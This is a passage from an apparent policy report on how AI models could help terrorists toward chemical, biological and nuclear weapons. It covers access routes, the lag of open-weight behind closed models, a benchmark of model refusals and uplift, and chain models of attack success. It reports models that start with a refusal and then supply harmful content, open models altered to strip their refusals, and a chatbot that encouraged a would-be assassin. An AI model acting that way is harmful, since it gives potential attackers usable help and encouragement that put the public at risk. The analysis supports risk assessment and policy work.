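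Their evidence is mostly expert judgement, as they acknowledge, because there are so few cases to study. If groups avoid these weapons because they distrust anything unfamiliar or cannot control the effects, they should remain reluctant even when better help is available. If they avoid them because guns and bombs are cheaper and easier, their reluctance would weaken as the other barriers weakened. The historical record cannot distinguish between these explanations, because unconventional weapons have always been both unfamiliar and difficult.

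Chemical weapons may already be moving away from the pattern. Vestergaard notes that states and terrorists have used them repeatedly against civilians in recent decades, while the use of biological weapons has remained rare. After its biological weapons failed, Aum turned to chemical ones, which it could make. Asahara concluded from these failures that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

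## Who can reach capable AI models and how terrorists have used them

Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit people who could give it technical advice. A group with the same aims today can also ask an AI model, often for free. How good the model is, and whether anyone outside the group notices the questions, depends largely on who holds the model's weights and whose computers run them.

### Six routes to a model

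| Route | Main cost to the user | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, ordinary account | Nothing, or a subscription | The provider | The provider |
| Hosted model for verified users | An identity and an employer that satisfy the provider | The provider, which also knows who the user is | The provider |
| Open-weight model | Computing power; the download is free | Nobody, unless the user rents the computers | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |
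| Open-weight model altered to remove refusals | Computing power, and perhaps some loss of quality | Nobody, unless the user rents the computers | Nobody, though websites can take down the copies they host |
| Stolen weights | A break-in or a corrupt insider, then a great deal of computing power | Nobody, unless the thief rents the computers | The developer, before the theft |
| Openly released biological AI model | Scientific training; the download is usually free | Nobody, unless the user rents the computers | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |

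An ordinary account on a hosted model is the easiest way to reach capable AI, and it leaves the most evidence. The provider can monitor and refuse requests, and Zhang notes that it can also change the model's filters or shut the system down. But the provider is a company, and resolution 1540 works through states. A government learns of a suspicious conversation only if the provider reports it or an investigator asks for it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence* describes a shooting that the perpetrator allegedly planned with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant. OpenAI did not contact the local police, despite recommendations from its own safety team.

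Some developers give only approved organisations access to their most capable systems. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, counts these limited-access programmes among AI companies' precautions against catastrophic misuse. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its capabilities in cyber operations. To gain access, a terrorist would need a false identity that passed the checks or a sympathiser inside an approved organisation. The second route is realistic, since Aum obtained its anthrax vaccine strain from a sympathiser.

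Downloading an open-weight model is free, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley (2026) says that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for an individual to run on a home computer, but that this obstacle disappears as soon as somebody with enough machines offers the model as a service. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that helps governments and technology companies respond to terrorist use of the internet.

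A hosted model can become available for download within days. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model from 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Until the weights were published, Moonshot could have refused a user or changed the model for everyone, but since then it has been able to do so only for customers of its own service.

Some people alter open-weight models so that they no longer refuse requests, then post them on the same public websites as the originals. Users therefore need no special skill to get a model that won't refuse. Altered models, particularly the largest ones, may perform measurably worse, but Hadley still considers them the most serious part of the problem. He does not want developers to stop publishing weights, because many organisations rely on open models for privacy, cost and control over their own systems.

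Supporters of open release also argue that it helps people protect themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used one to defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into its network in 2026. This argument is stronger for computer security than for weapons of mass destruction, because people can use a model to find and repair faulty software within hours, but a hospital cannot make its patients immune to a nerve agent.

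Stealing a closed model's weights would give an outsider its full capabilities at once. A state intelligence service seems more likely to steal them than a terrorist group, which can download a slightly weaker open-weight model instead. None of the cases of terrorist use described below involved stolen weights.

Academic groups often publish biological AI models with their code so that other researchers can check and reuse the work. Developers can train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests, but this safeguard does little for biological models because they process sequences rather than conversation.

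### How far open models lag behind

The best models are usually hosted, and open-weight models reach the same level later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the delay with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points, so open models have not been catching up on this measure.

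The lag varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months on its cyber tests in 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

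Public tests may also make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's figure, the average lag would be closer to eight months than four. The analysis also notes that some companies run open models badly for their customers, which could make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

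None of these figures measures the lag in knowledge useful for a biological or chemical weapon, but one result suggests it is small. Zhang reports that when OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for release in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The test scored answers to questions and did not measure laboratory skill.

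The lag between hosted models and open-weight models of similar ability limits how long controls on hosted models can work by themselves. Suppose that in January a hosted model becomes the first that could really help someone make a weapon, and its provider blocks that help. If the lag is four months, an open-weight model of similar ability appears in May. From then on, a determined user can get the help by running the open model, altered if necessary, even though the provider still blocks it on the hosted one.

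This period lasts six or seven months if the dangerous skill lags as cyber skills do. A user without access to powerful computers may have to wait longer, although Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. Theft of the model could end the period on the first day. Developers could extend it by withholding an open-weight model that failed a safety test, but the new voluntary review in the United States reportedly covers only closed models so far.

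A delay of four months to a year may matter more to an impulsive attacker than to a patient one. About one in five of the American terrorism cases described earlier took ten days or less to plan, and an impulsive attacker who is refused help might give up before the delay ends. Aum worked on its weapons for about five years. A group that patient could wait for an open-weight model and still have most of its programme ahead of it, and patient groups are the most likely to attempt a weapon of mass destruction. Hosted controls are therefore most useful for gaining time for other measures, such as checks on materials. Controls on each more capable hosted model gain more time, but the help available without any controls keeps improving.

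### What the help costs

Providers charge for language models by the *token*, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Epoch AI studied six tests over three years and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were recent and might not continue.

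A lower price per token does not always make a result cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers achieved much of the recent progress on difficult tests with models that cost more to run. *Reasoning models*, for instance, write out long intermediate working before they answer, and the customer pays for all of it. For some purposes, a better measure is the expected cost of one correct solution, including failed attempts. The paper cites other researchers' findings that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold a year on another. A task that costs $100 now would cost $2.50 after a year at Epoch AI's 40-fold rate, but about $31 at the 3.23-fold rate.

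*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in the market. Token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, and that of mid-range models about every 1.6 years. Flagship prices showed no clear downward trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

The difference hardly matters for a terrorist with a few questions, who can already get answers with a free account. It matters more for long projects in which a model takes many steps and makes repeated attempts. If the cost of finished work falls slowly, such projects will stay expensive for a lone actor for longer than token prices suggest. The difference would matter little to a group with Aum's budget of tens of millions of dollars.

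### How models respond to terrorist requests

Access to a model is of little use if the model refuses to help. Developers test for this themselves, but not uniformly. GNET found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the content it tests for, and that Anthropic used extremism as a scenario when testing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Neither company defines the term in those documents, and Google's equivalent for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

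On 1 July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, an independent test that it paid for itself. It says it took no money from any of the AI companies concerned. Its staff listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 27 models. The models, 23 open-weight and four closed, came from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* gives the number of graded outputs as 2,339.

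Each test consisted of one question in English and one answer. The testers wrote three versions of each request, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, no purpose, or a harmless one. To judge whether an answer provided uplift, they also searched the web for the same information, collected what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded the difference between those findings and the answer.

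Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the press release on the benchmark, reports that around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily provides. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, so a simple count of refusals can mislead. The models helped in 17 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the purpose the user gave, even though the technical content of the request was the same. Open-weight models that third parties had altered to remove refusals complied most often.

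Whether a model was open or closed did not fully explain the other results. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Hadley thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

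Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate, actionable detail. Hadley's example of such detail concerns explosives. Because the figures group explosives with weapons of mass destruction, they do not show how many models gave comparable help with a chemical or biological weapon.

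Hadley calls every result a lower bound because the testers asked only once and did not try to get past refusals. That is reasonable for how much the models would disclose, but the figures may not be a lower bound on the effect on real attacks. The graders judged text, and nobody tried to carry out a task with it, so "uplift" here means better information, not better performance. The average also gives a little-used open model the same weight as a chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users, and the altered models raise it.

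The benchmark's graders thought that, for around a third of the answers, an attacker could not have found everything with a search engine, which counters a familiar objection that search engines already provide it all. Hadley adds that a model can do harm without revealing a secret, because over a long exchange it can correct small mistakes, settle doubts and make a lone user feel that somebody takes the plan seriously.

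### Propaganda and recruitment

The strongest evidence that terrorists use AI comes from propaganda, because anyone can examine the finished product. *Technology Evolves the Tactics*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes a video that an account supporting Islamic State released in March 2025. In it, an AI-generated presenter explained how to make a bomb from household items. The instructions themselves could have come from an older manual rather than from AI.

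In February 2026 Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, presented the Secretary-General's latest report on Islamic State to the Security Council. He said that terrorists increasingly used AI and other technologies for radicalisation and recruitment, especially of children and young people, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that a Council statement on terrorism in September 2026 expressed concern about the internet and drones but did not mention AI.

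Terrorists also use AI in poorer countries. Kiria Borak, a security analyst who studies West Africa, told The Media Line that AI-generated recruitment material and propaganda were already common there, including in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where relatively few people have internet access. She worries most about social media recommendation systems, which show more of the material to anyone who looks at a little of it. Her evidence shows how widely the material has spread, but not how many people it has persuaded to join a group.

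### Attack planning and explosives

The most detailed account of a terrorist organisation using AI comes from Nigeria. On 10 July 2026 the New York Times reported on research by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in the north-east, and of its rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* says she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. They described AI use in weapons work, tactical planning, the group's security and reviews after missions.

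The interviewees described organised use. Both factions had set up special AI units, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, and Islamic State had reportedly trained commanders. The former fighters named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, all widely available. One explained the attraction in an interview quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." In one episode from the New York Times report, quoted by the link blog skybrian, fighters regrouped and consulted AI before launching another assault.

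Ndagi's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says* notes that the fighters took ideas from action films as well as from AI. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports the researchers' view that AI mainly made existing tactics more efficient and was less a source of new weapons.

Juelich's study is good evidence that these groups used chatbots regularly, because members of both factions described it in person. It is weaker evidence of how much the chatbots helped, because former fighters may exaggerate or credit AI with a success that had other causes. The press reports all depend on the same 27 people. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that most of the use dates from 2024. The AI companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved considerably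 since then. The models had also become more capable, so they could have become either more or less useful to such groups overall.

Criminal cases provide another kind of evidence, because investigators can recover a suspect's conversations and a court can test them. These cases often involve individuals acting without a terrorist organisation, and sometimes without a political motive. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) summarises a study that discusses a man accused of starting a January 2025 fire in California that killed 12 people. According to the study, he used ChatGPT to plan the arson, but the accusation still has to be proved. In the study's other example, an older British case, a chatbot encouraged a man who intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle. The quoted exchange contains praise and reassurance but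 no technical advice.

Digital Public Square mentions attacks in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida where the perpetrators may have used AI for planning. Tech Against Terrorism tracks incidents like these and has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism, and a link to a death does not mean the attack would have failed without AI. Hadley expects the count to look small before long, because prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier.

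Almost all the documented use involved ordinary commercial services, although Hadley argues that an altered open-weight model is close to an ideal tool for terrorists because it is cheap, adaptable and unobserved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that groups will rely on both commercial and open tools, and that the effect will be cumulative, not revolutionary. Fighters who were getting useful answers from a free chatbot had little reason to run their own model. But the record is also biased towards hosted models, because providers keep logs, while a private copy leaves none outside the user's own computer. If safeguards on hosted models improve, some users will have more reason to switch to private copies, and nobody will be able to count them.

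AI companies' reports on misuse are also limited, because a company can report only on systems that it can observe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and groups associated with states use AI in cyberattacks.

### Drones

Armed groups' use of drones is well documented, but AI's part in it is not. Vision of Humanity reports that recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025 and that 565 armed groups, including national militaries, carried out at least one. A person can fly most drones by remote control, so these numbers do not measure the use of AI. Borak said that tests of AI-guided targeting were already under way, which she considered a concern for both terrorist use and counter-terrorism. Asking a chatbot for advice on planning a drone attack would be a different use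 of AI, closer to what Juelich's interviewees described.

### Chemical and biological weapons

None of the cases above involved a chemical or biological weapon. Published concern about such weapons comes mostly from tests of what models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 could assist moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Neither the company statements nor the safety tests show that a terrorist has tried to use AI to develop a chemical or biological weapon.

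Boko Haram's use of AI in Nigeria is early, limited evidence on whether better advice changes what violent groups want. Its factions had AI units, training and several chatbots, and former members described using them for bombs, tactics and repairs. This fits the older pattern of violent groups keeping to methods they know, but supports it only weakly. The models of 2024 were much less capable than those of 2026, and an insurgency that holds territory and fights soldiers has different needs from a sect that wants to end the world.

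## How AI could change each step from intention to weapon

The Boko Haram members who consulted chatbots already had weapons, territory and years of combat experience. A group that wants a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon has to complete a longer series of tasks, most of them new to it, and failure at any one can end the attempt. AI could help a lot with some of these tasks and very little with others.

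Bajema and Zarka divide the series into five stages, from research to delivery. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six and identifies the main barrier at each. That barrier is information when a group chooses an agent and plans the attack, and tacit knowledge when it modifies and prepares the agent. A simpler division covers every class of weapon: planning, obtaining materials, producing the agent or device, delivering it, and avoiding detection throughout.

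### What AI could add at each step

Language models help most with planning, by explaining unfamiliar science, bringing together scattered papers and comparing options. They also make plausible mistakes, particularly on subjects with little reliable public data, and a user needs some expertise to notice them. Many of the specialists Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice. That seems right for a beginner who asks once, but it is less convincing for someone who can return to the model after every failure and ask what went wrong.

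Bajema and Zarka also ask why a weapons programme would need AI, since states solved many of the technical problems decades ago without it. AI may add little for a state with its own archives, but it could save a terrorist group without them months of reading, even if it produced no new knowledge. Good advice might also have steered Aum Shinrikyo away from unworkable projects such as its earthquake machine.

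When a group looks for materials, a model can explain what a piece of equipment does or help someone pose as a legitimate customer, but it cannot supply the goods. A seller, a customs officer or a colleague with a key still has to release the item, and any of them can refuse.

During production, AI would probably help most with troubleshooting. Experiments fail for many reasons, and a novice often cannot tell which one applies. A model can suggest causes, but only from what the user describes or shows it, and it cannot do the work by hand. Bajema and Zarka stress that a design that succeeds in a simulation may fail as a physical object, and that making a small sample is different from making a usable quantity safely and in secret. They add that AI has little data on how to turn a biological agent into a weapon, because the work has no civilian use.

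AI can also help plan delivery and guide a vehicle. *Overview of Emerging Technologies with an Impact on Chemical Disarmament*, an article from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), treats commercial drones as a possible means of spreading chemicals. But a group would struggle to rehearse an attack under real conditions without being detected. Respondents to Bajema and Zarka's survey counted help with planning an attack and AI-generated disinformation among the most immediate threats. Disinformation could spread panic after even a small attack, which would increase the harm but not make the weapon easier to build.

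AI could make a plot harder or easier to detect. A model could replace some of the advisers a group would otherwise recruit, any of whom might inform on it, and a smaller team is less conspicuous. But a conversation with a hosted model leaves a record with the provider, and physical work still produces deliveries, injuries and smells like those Aum's neighbours complained about.

### Multiplying the steps

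A simple model shows how help at one step affects the whole attempt. The chance of success equals the chance of completing the first step, multiplied by the chance of completing the second given success at the first, and so on to the end:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by the harm from a successful attack to estimate the expected yearly harm.

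The figures in this table are invented. Detection can happen at any time, so the detection column gives the chance that nobody stops a group that would otherwise have succeeded.

| Case | Planning | Materials | Production | Delivery | Undetected | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00045 |
| Better planning | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00081 |
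| Better planning, and production twice as likely to succeed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00162 |
| Every step except production certain | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Without AI, about one attempt in 2,200 succeeds. Better planning raises that to about one in 1,200, and better planning and production together raise it to about one in 600. The last row shows that the overall chance of success can never exceed the chance of completing the least likely step. Even if AI made every other step certain, 19 groups in 20 would still fail at production.

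In the table, better planning alone nearly doubles the chance of success, so help with planning is not harmless even if production remains difficult. The overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. But a planning chance of 0.5 can at most double, while a production chance of 0.05 could rise twentyfold. Help with planning therefore raises the risk at first, but further help adds little.

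The number of attempts matters just as much. At the original odds, 100 attempts give 0.045 expected successes and 200 give 0.09, the same increase as doubling the chance of success at one step. AI might well raise both the odds and the number of attempts, because people who would never have started may decide they now have a chance. If attempts double to 200 and the chance of success per attempt rises to 0.00162, the expected number of successes is 0.324, more than seven times the original figure.

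### Where the multiplication can mislead

The formula is exact only if the chance of each step is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose that one group in ten always succeeds at both production and delivery, while the other nine always fail at both. The average chance at each step is 0.1, and multiplying the averages gives 0.01. But the chance that a randomly chosen group completes both steps is 0.1, because any group that manages production also manages delivery. Anterola and colleagues address this by estimating separate chances for each level of skill, which helps if the estimators know how skill at one step relates to skill at the others.

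An improvement at one step can also raise the chance of success at another. For example, a group that finishes production sooner gives the police less time to find it.

Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If a group has three independent ways to obtain something, each with a 0.1 chance of success, its chance of succeeding with at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Anterola and colleagues think this applies to obtaining a biological agent and to delivering it, so a model that allows only one route at these steps will underestimate the risk. They leave open how many real alternatives there are. Alternatives add very little to the chance of success if they all require the same skill that the group lacks.

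A group may also try more than once. If each try at production had a 5 per cent chance of success and the tries were independent, ten tries would give the group about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are not independent, because a group may repeat the same mistake or learn from it. AI troubleshooting could therefore matter more over a long programme than its effect on a single experiment suggests, although each further try takes time and materials and risks discovery.

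The most serious limitation is the lack of data. Analysts of cyberattacks can check their estimates against thousands of recorded incidents. Anterola and colleagues say there are no such outcomes for sophisticated biological attacks, so the probabilities are still based on structured expert judgement. They decline to estimate the number of attempts or the deaths per attack. The arithmetic is useful for working out which changes would matter, but not for estimating how likely an attack is.

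### How the classes of weapon differ

Obtaining fissile material is the limiting step in building a nuclear weapon. If a group has a one-in-a-million chance of getting enough, its chance of building a working bomb cannot be higher, however much physics it learns from a model. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help with simulations, component design and some manufacturing, with most of the benefit going to states. The basic science is already public, but detailed design information is classified, so little of it is available to train ordinary models. For non-state actors, Bajema and Zarka see more use for AI in reconnaissance, such as identifying key staff or weaknesses in a site's physical security. The nuclear danger from a terrorist with AI is therefore more likely to involve theft than manufacture.

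A radiological device needs very little science and no fissile material, but it does need a radioactive source, such as those that hospitals and industry use. Someone who already has a strong source would gain little from a chatbot, so security at the sites that hold these sources matters much more than restrictions on advice.

Chemical weapons usually require large quantities of ingredients, known as precursors, because a chemical does not multiply after its release. AI can propose new toxic molecules and predict their properties, but existing agents are already effective, so a terrorist group has little reason to do the extra work of inventing one. Bajema and Zarka judge that automated chemistry lags behind automated biology because chemical reactions require complicated conditions and safe handling.

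UNICRI is more concerned, and lists automated molecule design, 3D printing and compact chemical plants among the technologies that could produce new kinds of chemical weapon. It warns that non-state actors could misuse compact plants, and that such plants pose a problem for inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Smaller equipment would make a plant easier to hide, but the operator would still need precursors and, to attack a large crowd, a substantial amount of the finished chemical. UNICRI also acknowledges that new technology has improved the detection and destruction of toxic chemicals.

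Biological agents can reproduce, so a small amount can become a large one. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of laboratories in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out, makes this point about accidents. These laboratories usually handle small amounts, which limits the damage from most chemical accidents but may not limit it if a pathogen escapes. The same reasoning applies to deliberate releases.

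Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and botulinum toxin cannot reproduce at all, so an attacker using either would have to expose each victim directly. Aum Shinrikyo chose both for its biological attacks. A contagious virus would need much less material and a simpler delivery, but its maker could not control where it spread, which might deter a group with a population of its own to protect.

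Knowledge and skill account for a larger share of the difficulty of making biological weapons than of making other weapons of mass destruction, so biological weapons would be affected most if AI could replace skilled people.

### Biological AI models and automated laboratories

A language model mainly gives advice, but a biological AI model can affect the agent itself by proposing changes to a protein or a genome. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

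Chan and colleagues rank by difficulty several achievements that people often confuse. Predicting a protein's structure is among the easier ones. Improving an existing protein or designing a new one is harder, and writing a whole genome is harder still. The genome then has to produce a living organism. To be dangerous, that organism would also have to infect people, spread between them and survive outside the laboratory.

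Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and obtained 16 viable viruses in laboratory tests. The designs started from a small, well-known phage, and a later study found that Evo 2's viable genomes stayed close to known sequences. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and then showing in the laboratory that it worked. They also think the barriers between design and physical production are shrinking.

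*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) assesses how one protein model, ESM3, could affect seven steps from intention to release. It concludes that the model could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. These are subjective judgements about what is plausible, and no experiment compared how long a team took with and without the model. Bajema and Zarka note that there is little data on weaponisation, which casts some doubt on the finding for that step, because a model cannot reliably predict how an agent will behave in conditions its training data did not cover.

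Automated laboratories can do some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, which combines AI agents with a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people did by hand. In other experiments, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA correctly using scripts written by an OpenAI model. An AI system called CRISPR-GPT guided junior researchers through successful gene-editing experiments. Anterola and colleagues describe LabOS, which assists people in the laboratory through smart glasses and robots.

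These results weaken the claim that AI cannot affect practical skill. But they come from harmless tasks in legitimate laboratories, with the right equipment and specialists nearby. Somebody still has to buy, supply and repair the robots. Specialists told Bajema and Zarka that automation also creates a need for new practical skills, such as recognising when a machine has gone wrong.

An attacker could avoid the cost of equipment by using a commercial laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. But the laboratory could examine the order, as a supplier of materials can. If the laboratory were fully automated, it would have no technicians who might notice something odd about the work.

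### Novices and experts

AI can help novices do what experts already know how to do, which Bajema and Zarka call "uplift", or help experts do what nobody has done before, which they call "raising the ceiling". Uplift mainly increases the number of people who could make a serious attempt, while raising the ceiling may increase the harm that each success would do. Testing whether AI helps novices make a dangerous known virus gives little information about whether it helps experts make a new one.

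People with some scientific training may gain more from AI than complete beginners. The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's study expected the greatest benefit in biology to go to people with intermediate expertise, such as trained scientists with no experience of weapons, and to state programmes working on new agents. In chemistry, they thought people with some background would benefit most. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that users with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

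How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. A lone actor who gets good advice must still do all the work, while a group can divide it between members with different skills. An insider at a laboratory may already have access and equipment that an outsider would struggle to obtain. States gain less relative to their existing capabilities, which are already high, but Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest improvement could matter more when added to a state's staff and facilities.

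Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain model in *Who Should We Fear More* to ask whether the greater danger comes from many weak actors or a few powerful ones. They assumed that power is very unevenly distributed, with a few powerful actors and many weak ones, and that a more powerful actor is more likely to complete each step. According to the abstract, an attack that requires many steps would most likely come from a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

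Suppose, as another invented example, that there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor has a 0.1 chance of completing each step and a strong actor has a 0.9 chance. With five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.01 for the 1,000 weak actors combined and 0.59 for the strong actor. With two steps, it is 10 for the weak actors and 0.81 for the strong one. Removing steps helps weak actors far more because each step cuts their chance of success by 90%, compared with 10% for a strong actor.

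*The Case for ESM3* uses this result to argue that making several steps easier has much the same effect as shortening the chain. Montague (2023) notes, as Sandberg and Nelson did, that their conclusion about weak actors might not hold if one step is much harder than the rest. If nearly every weak actor fails at production, making the other steps easier would not make weak actors the main danger.

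### Whether AI removes the main obstacle in biology

Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI's effect on the spread of these weapons is evolutionary and not yet revolutionary. Their survey respondents saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser" that most helps people who already have skill and resources. The survey had about 150 questions. Each core question drew 17 to 53 answers, mostly from specialists in the United States and allied countries, so the results reflect what a small but well-informed group believed in 2025.

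Sceptics can also point to earlier alarms. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique of common assumptions about engineered organisms, quotes a 2003 article which predicted that home molecular laboratories were "not far off". A 2008 article imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. Amateur biology grew, but there is no record of a wave of attacks from garages. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat better tools as a substitute for skill. It is weaker evidence about AI, because users could not ask the earlier tools questions when an experiment failed.

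The opposing view is that biological attacks are rare mainly because would-be attackers lack the technical ability, and that AI could remove this obstacle. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Much of its argument depends on this claim about motive. Bajema and Zarka, by contrast, think that most violent groups would keep to familiar weapons even if others became easier to make. The two sides disagree about how far AI can raise the probability of the least likely step in the chain, and about how many people would then try.

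In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the research organisation GovAI, examined the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people would cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He supposed that future AI would enable another 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help people design workable attack plans. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent.

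Most of that increase comes from a larger pool of capable people. Righetti estimated the number who could engineer a virus without being caught would grow from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows more slowly than the pool, at least partly because he assumed the newly capable graduates would be much less likely to try than trained biologists. He also assumed graduates would become twice as likely to try as they are now. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all with no attack and a few with an enormous number of deaths.

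Six subject specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent with AI. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the reviewers put their numbers into the same model and the ranges are wide. Righetti's own estimate with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. He notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. His result also assumes that AI gives graduates that much practical help, and he leaves open whether any system does.

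Righetti's estimate covers only lone attackers, a common focus that others question. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author on the chain model. Hersman and Nelson argue that AI companies concentrate too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. Their objection has merit, because groups can pool skills that a lone actor lacks. Righetti says his estimate is best read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level, because it leaves out those other attackers.

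The two views are closer than their conclusions suggest. Bajema and Zarka describe AI as it was in 2025 and name developments that would change their minds, including robots that can do manual work and models that match human knowledge across every field. Most of these changes would not weaken their scepticism about nuclear weapons, because advice cannot produce fissile material. In biology, their scepticism rests on the difficulty of practical steps that researchers are already beginning to automate. Anterola and colleagues accept that those steps still hold attackers back, but they treat this as a temporary barrier that must be checked repeatedly. So far, most tests measure planning and design, and none of the indicators they reviewed measures delivery directly.

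## What trials of AI assistance have found

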